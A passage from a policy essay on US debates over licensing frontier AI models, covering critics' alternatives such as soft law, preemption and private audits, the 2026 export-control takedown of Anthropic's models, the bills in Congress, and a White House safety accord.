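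The reply is strong for the largest training runs but weakens as methods improve. If computing needs fell as fast as Ball expected costs to fall, a model that now takes 100,000 chips would take 1,000 in two years, a number far more organisations own. A government trying to control a particular dangerous capability would then have to watch more and more computers, and Thierer's warning would become more realistic. Further training of an existing model is also much harder to detect because it needs far less computing.

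Carpenter and Ezell partly agreed with him about China. They wrote that foreign laboratories could undermine an American approval system and that shared rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because the harm from AI can spread across borders. But they also noted that European drug regulation, once looser than American regulation, moved towards the American standard instead of causing the United States to loosen its own. Drug companies want to sell in both markets, though, and a state-backed AI laboratory may not care about selling to Americans.

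David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, made a similar point that May. According to Tech Policy Press, he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and he thought hardening American systems was the better response. If he was right, a domestic licence would delay that threat only briefly. It could still help prevent accidents caused by American models, or hinder attackers who would otherwise use them.

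### The power to punish a company

Americans for Prosperity warned in 2023 that licensing gives the government "an incredible tool" to make companies do what it prefers. With the Biden administration in mind, the group asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a licence for GIPPR, its equivalent of ChatGPT. Three years later a Republican administration made a company much larger than TUSK withdraw its models, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law.

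The administration had come into office opposed to this kind of control, but it began to reconsider because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws in software. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying a possible executive order under which future models that could create vulnerabilities would be released only after they had "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she feared that model evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration.

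The White House soon softened Hassett's message. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". Later that month, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped persuade Trump not to sign an order that would have created a government testing regime, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Trump signed a version on 2 June. He asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation was voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the critics had won on paper.

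Ten days later, Anthropic took two models offline for all its customers: Mythos 5, which only selected users could reach, and Fable 5, a more limited version that it had released widely that week. The Commerce Department had ordered it to deny the models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called these export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

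Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger, and Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow workaround that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

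There were reasons to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. These events are close to what Americans for Prosperity had described, though they don't prove that officials invented the security concern.

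Thierer and Chilson opposed the order even though they disliked Anthropic's support for regulation. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026), they predicted that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would make companies slow new releases. They wrote that the government shouldn't hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". Thierer told Politico that "politically unfavored actors" shouldn't have to pull their models off the global market late on a Friday to satisfy people in an administration. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) reports that he now considered the vetting process "not voluntary at all".

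Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to the models began to return the next day, after they had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

### Would a licensing law have prevented this?

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government was going to control whether frontier models were available. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order didn't meet those standards.

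But the Commerce Department did use a licence, and it based the order on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The export rules let the department tell a company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised serious doubts about this use of the power. The letter covered nearly all foreigners but cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and someone who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

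The episode shows that a statute protects companies only if it limits what officials can do. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern and named no test the models had failed. A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons, a deadline and quick review by a judge. A licensed company would also normally have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before losing its licence. With those protections, Anthropic would have had a much better chance of keeping Fable available while it argued its case.

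No law could remove all discretion, because someone has to decide whether a workaround is trivial or dangerous, and the tests leave plenty of room for disagreement. An official who wanted to hurt a company could settle every doubtful result against it. Two developments later in 2026 added to this concern. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A licensing agency could face the same pressure.

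The events of June are therefore evidence mainly against gatekeeping without clear legal limits, and only partly against licensing itself. They also expose a weakness in the critics' position. Blocking a licensing law didn't protect Anthropic, because the government used export controls instead. Preventing political control over AI models would require restricting those older powers too.

### The bills in Congress

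Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a different kind of law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information on request, including code and weights. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

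The bill stops short of the licence the two senators outlined in 2023 because it sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, it requires testing but doesn't give the regulator a veto over the results. Officials would therefore have less room to punish a company for its politics, though they could still delay a release by claiming that the developer hadn't handed over enough information. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, which could later lead to a full licence.

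Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations, an open-ended pause on AI development and a new cabinet department to monitor and control the technology. They also thought Sanders was contradicting himself, because he had proposed funding public programmes from the profits of the industry he now wanted to restrain, and they suspected that his real aim was government control.

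A contradiction between two bills is weak evidence of a hidden motive, and someone who believes superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe would accept a smaller industry to prevent one. Thierer and Thielman's worry about power is more convincing. The president appoints the head of a cabinet department and can fire them at will, so the bill would make it easy for the White House to control the whole industry. The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley outline, by contrast, called for an independent oversight body.

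## What the critics would do instead of licensing

Thierer and Chilson base their alternatives on an argument about expertise from their 2023 Federalist Society essay. The usual reason to create an agency, they wrote, is that a job needs specialised knowledge. AI engineers share a core of technical knowledge, but someone deciding how police or carmakers may use AI mostly needs to understand policing or cars. Dozens of agencies already employ people who do. An AI agency would therefore duplicate their work or, if it took over their decisions, regulate the whole economy as a "shadow legislator".

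The case for relying on existing sector agencies is convincing for AI that does a particular job. The FDA's device reviewers know better than an AI specialist which mistakes in a diagnostic tool would hurt patients. But some dangers, such as an ability to write malware, come from the model itself and exist before anyone applies it in a particular industry. No sector agency specialises in them. Thierer and Chilson conceded there might be "some advantage in collecting the technical expertise in one place", and Wheeler, who also rejected licences, still wanted a dedicated regulator.

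### Existing agencies, courts and soft law

Under the critics' plan, each agency would handle AI in the products it already oversees. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can recall unsafe cars, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Congress would add to an agency's powers only after finding a gap in them. Thierer defended this approach at a Brookings panel on 14 September 2023, where he joked that he had become "an apologist for the administrative state".

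Courts would handle much of the rest. People harmed by an AI system could sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and the prospect of paying damages would make developers careful without requiring them to get permission first. But Thierer's support for lawsuits has limits. He attacked a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn partly for its "open-ended liability provisions", in a passage quoted in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*.

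The critics' third tool is soft law, which includes standards, codes of conduct, guidance and voluntary audits that shape behaviour without being legally binding. R Street's *How to avoid federal over-regulation of artificial intelligence* also lists insurance and outside accreditation among Thierer's examples. His main model is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for AI risks, identify what could go wrong, measure those risks and decide how to handle them.

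There is no fine for ignoring the framework, but it can still matter if a customer writes it into a contract, an insurer asks about it, or a court treats following it as a sign of reasonable care. Thierer wanted NIST and another Commerce Department agency to run a standing committee that would bring companies and other interested groups together as problems came up. Microsoft praised the same framework in 2023 while asking for licences, so it is possible to accept soft law and still support licensing.

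### Narrow bills, with licensing as a last resort

In autumn 2023, R Street's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) set out which bills Thierer thought Congress might achieve. Among them were:

- the National AI Commission Act, which would have had experts study how to regulate AI and whether agencies could cope;
- a proposal by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar for NIST to help develop standards that companies would certify themselves against, with some government enforcement;
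- the CREATE AI Act, to give researchers low-cost access to computing;
- narrow measures on AI and biosecurity, nuclear launches, and the government's own use of automated decisions.

Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the commission bill, explained at the same Brookings event why he didn't want to rely on narrow laws. His facial recognition bill had taken more than two years of work with interested groups, and he thought Congress could never pass a separate law for every harmful use. Regulators can also correct their own mistakes, whereas fixing a bad statute takes another act of Congress. Lieu hadn't decided between a single AI agency and more power for several existing ones, so the commission on Thierer's list could have recommended the AI agency Thierer opposed.

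The outlook also advised lawmakers to study licensing and controls on computing, and to "consider them only as a last resort if other options or remedies fail". Thierer's opposition was therefore conditional, but he didn't explain what would count as failure. A supporter of licensing would want to know that beforehand if the first clear failure could be a disaster.

### Doubts about mandatory audits and transparency

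Thierer and Chilson expected Congress to turn to disclosure rules if it couldn't agree on a new agency, and they called this "the transparency trap". They argued that food labels and privacy notices have little effect on what consumers do, and that even the people who train a neural network generally can't explain its decisions.

Thierer and Chilson had more objections to compulsory audits. They argued that an accountant can check whether the numbers add up, but no scientific method can rank privacy, accuracy and safety when an algorithm has to trade one for another. Companies also update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. They added that each formal sign-off would give AI's opponents another chance to block a product, and that officials might use audits to interfere with speech. They did not object to voluntary audits.

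The point about values is a good one for fairness audits, where two competent auditors can disagree about whether a hiring tool treats applicants equally. It matters less for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can give a model a test network and see whether it breaks in, although someone still has to decide how much ability is too much. Constant updates are a serious problem if every version needs an audit, but an auditor could examine a company's safety procedures instead.

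At Brookings, Thierer sounded more open to disclosure. He said he wouldn't argue against transparency "in almost anything", though trade secrets and security would limit it. He also said he was "all right with certain types of registration".

### Overriding state laws

In 2025 the critics turned to the states. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained a House plan to stop states and cities from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. This would have been federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like comparable software. For example, a state could have punished discrimination by any automated lending system, but it couldn't have required impact assessments only from lenders that used AI.

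The House passed the moratorium in May as part of a budget bill. Blackburn negotiated a five-year compromise in the Senate but then opposed it, saying Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, according to the Center for American Progress.

Frazier and Thierer had answered Blackburn's kind of objection in advance, pointing out that consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws would have remained in force. They also noted that in the 1990s Congress had limited state telecommunications rules and internet taxes without creating a new regulatory system to replace them. LawAI, by contrast, described the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The laws Frazier and Thierer listed give people remedies, but mostly after something has gone wrong, and they don't make a developer disclose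 its safety plans beforehand.

Thierer offered more of a replacement that September, when he asked a House subcommittee to preempt state rules on frontier developers and models (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would oversee frontier safety and security in place of the states, and Congress could give them more authority and funding. He was also open to federal transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". States would keep their general laws and control over how their own police, schools and election officials used AI.

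Thierer argued that state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models. This moved him closer to accepting a specialised federal body, since CAISI would have the pooled technical knowledge whose value he and Chilson had played down in 2023. He didn't specify what new authority CAISI should get. If Congress let it refuse a release, CAISI would be running a licensing system.

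#### Who gains from preemption

Thierer told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending around the country, and that paperwork favours companies with the resources to handle it. Democratic governors in Colorado, Connecticut and New York had also complained about conflicting state rules. A single national rule could especially help a small company that sells a chatbot or hiring tool in many states.

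Laws on frontier developers are different because removing them would mainly relieve the largest companies, including OpenAI, which had supported the moratorium. By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois required leading developers to publish safety and security frameworks. The critics judged licensing by whom it would burden and whom it would benefit. By that test, preempting frontier laws without a federal replacement looks like a benefit to incumbents. Replacing them with equivalent federal duties would keep the obligation but spare companies from following several versions of it.

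Mollenkamp reported in *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* that the White House's four-page March plan called for broad preemption, no new regulator and no "open-ended liability" for AI companies. This was close to what Thierer had been asking for, although the plan also asked Congress to protect children and copyright holders. Fortune (2026) noted in August that more than 250 state lawmakers opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws before Congress had created meaningful protections.

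After Democrats won the November midterms, Thierer predicted in R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress would prefer investigations to a comprehensive AI law, leaving states to add rules that burden small companies and threaten open-source AI. Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Charles Koch helped found in the 1970s, was more hopeful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono argued that Democrats had a reason to accept light-touch rules on the most serious concerns, because any law would have to survive a presidential veto. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono had insisted that a federal framework must preempt state law to do any good.

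Some supporters of regulation also want federal leadership. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued that Congress rather than the states should act decisively, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They wanted Washington to control the technology, whereas Thierer mainly wanted to protect AI development from a patchwork of rules.

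### Dean Ball's plan to audit the developers

Dean Ball agreed with Thierer about the dangers of a central regulator, but by 2026 he wanted much closer scrutiny of the leading companies. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that Trump's June executive order, though labeled voluntary, had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." He pointed to the order against Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials with no standard to apply would keep refusing, which would hurt developers because they earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale.

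The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that employed Ball and has received Koch money, posted the essay on 26 June. Ball would soon have a more direct interest, since he had announced eight days earlier, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. His plan would put new duties on OpenAI but could also give it legal protection.

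Ball proposed turning the state disclosure laws into federal law. Private auditors would check whether developers followed their published safety plans and examine how they controlled the use of AI to build better AI. A federal agency or council would certify the auditors. The government could require audits of the largest developers, or it could offer legal protection or access to government contracts to companies that passed. Ball preferred private auditors because they could pay technical experts more than the government can, buy computing power quickly, and perhaps win the trust of foreign regulators.

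His plan regulates the company instead of each model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already defended this approach. Regulating the company avoids the moving computing threshold and covers models that a company uses internally but never releases. It also partly answers Thierer's complaint about rapid updates, since an auditor wouldn't have to start again with each version.

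| | Thierer | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| What rules should cover | Uses and outcomes | The largest developers, including their internal use of AI |
| Audits | Voluntary; sceptical of mandates | Certified private auditors, with compulsion or rewards |
| State laws on frontier developers | Preempt; open to federal transparency rules | Turn the disclosure laws into federal law |
| Oversight of frontier safety | NIST and CAISI | Mainly private auditors, with security agencies testing for some threats |

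Ball and Thierer also disagreed about how serious a threat state disclosure laws were. Ball thought people around the administration had been wrong to treat those laws as more dangerous than the catastrophic risks the laws addressed. He also had doubts about CAISI, which Thierer's plan relied on. Senior officials had fired its new head within days, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the Mythos crisis.

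Ball acknowledged the most obvious weakness of his plan, that auditors would begin by checking companies against rules the companies had written. He argued that the leading developers were currently best placed to write those rules, and that auditors would learn enough over a few years to help improve them. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a stricter version from Fathom, a group Ball has worked with, in which independent bodies would test the products themselves.

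LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to private certifiers in general. It raises the problem Bullock saw in Anthropic's draft bill, that auditors would compete to be lenient. Government certification of the auditors helps only if officials are willing to remove lax ones. To recognize which auditors are lax, officials would need some of the expertise the plan was supposed to supply from outside.

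Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed something similar in their draft Great American AI Act, which combined independent verification with broad preemption of state laws. LawAI thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Stout (2026) had replied to an earlier essay by Ball from a free-market position in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, warning that a remedy should target the point where a risk arises and not everything labelled AI.

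### Testing the plan on a model that helps attackers

A developer might plan to release a general-purpose model that can help attackers break into hospitals, banks and power companies. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety raised this danger at the Brookings panel, predicting that within a few years anybody might have bots able to "hack and destroy critical infrastructure". Mythos became a concrete example of the danger in 2026.

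None of the agencies that Thierer and Chilson named has clear power to stop the release. The FDA reviews medical products, and the highway safety agency deals with vehicles. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law, but it would have to show that releasing the model was an unfair or deceptive practice. That would be easier if the company had lied about its safeguards than if it had honestly described a dangerous model. CAISI can test the model if the developer cooperates, but it can't block its release.

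The White House faced the same problem in May. Scaling Laws' *Rapid Response* (2026), a podcast episode with Ball, discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to vet models before release. In June, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, a power it already had. The critics had generally recommended that existing agencies use existing powers, but Thierer and Chilson opposed this order.

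Lawsuits would also leave large gaps. The attacker may be anonymous, penniless or abroad, so victims would probably sue the developer. They would have to show which model the attacker used, that the developer had been careless or had sold a defective product, and that the developer should pay for somebody else's crime. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Suppose attackers using the model would do $10 billion of damage. If victims could trace a fifth of it to the model and won half of those claims, the developer would pay $1 billion. A safeguard costing $2 billion that prevented all the damage would be well worth it for the public, but the threat of lawsuits alone wouldn't persuade the company to buy it. Ball's 2025 proposal would weaken that threat further by protecting certified developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm, when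 customers misuse a model. Under that plan, audits would have to be good enough to make up for the missing lawsuits.

Insurance could help, because an insurer might charge a reckless developer more or refuse to cover it. But insurers lack a trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, according to another commentary in Fortune (2026). Thierer's soft law includes insurance, so it may need some of the independent audits that he was reluctant to require.

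Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the main 2023 paper in favour of licensing, accepted much of Thierer's case at Brookings. She agreed that the FDA, the FTC and tort law were useful, and that the government shouldn't jump straight to licences. But she thought existing tools couldn't keep up with AI's speed and complexity, especially when academic laboratories could no longer reproduce the largest models. Thierer answered that he could think of no technology that had received more study before its widespread use. But public debate doesn't reveal what a company has found in its private tests, which was the information Hadfield wanted.

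Hadfield proposed a national registry as a first step. Nobody could sell or use the services of a frontier model unless its developer had registered it and disclosed its size, training data, capabilities and test results. The government could also cancel a registration if the company supplied the model to the wrong users. This goes well beyond notifying an agency, and the power to cancel makes it partly a licence. In the hacking case, simple registration would only warn officials, while Hadfield's version would also let them restrict who could use the model, if they understood the danger in time.

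Hendrycks wanted to control the computing power needed to train such models. Thierer doubted this would work internationally, and said China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers against 118 in the United States. Hendrycks replied that those figures probably counted machines built on ordinary processors, while American companies dominated the specialised chips used for AI. Controlling those chips could delay new frontier models, but it could not hold back models already published abroad.

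Stopping the release would also keep the model from defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Ball argued that society needs broad access to get this benefit, and the critics' plan protects that access better than a licence would. A licence could instead allow a staged release, with hospitals and software companies getting the model first, but only if the agency could tell which users were defenders.

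### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement that relied on many of the tools of soft law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) added that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

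The accord matches the critics' preferences in some important ways, since it creates no licence and places no new legal duties on small developers that didn't sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the commitments were "morally binding", with room for legislation later. In the hacking case, an outside auditor might find weak safeguards before release, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make the company fix them.

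It is less clear how free the companies were to refuse. Thierer had said at Brookings that companies' promises to the White House were "not really all that voluntary". A sword of Damocles hung over them, he said, "and some of that's okay". In 2026 he and Chilson used the same image to condemn the order against Anthropic. The two positions are compatible if the first threat is a general law passed by Congress and the second is an unexplained order against one company. But an administration that can issue such orders can also use them to enforce its voluntary agreements.

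The accord doesn't remove the risk of capture either. If the six companies help write the standards and choose their own auditors, they could turn their existing practices into the test that customers and insurers expect every developer to pass. Smaller rivals might then face much of the cost of a licence without any law requiring one. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.
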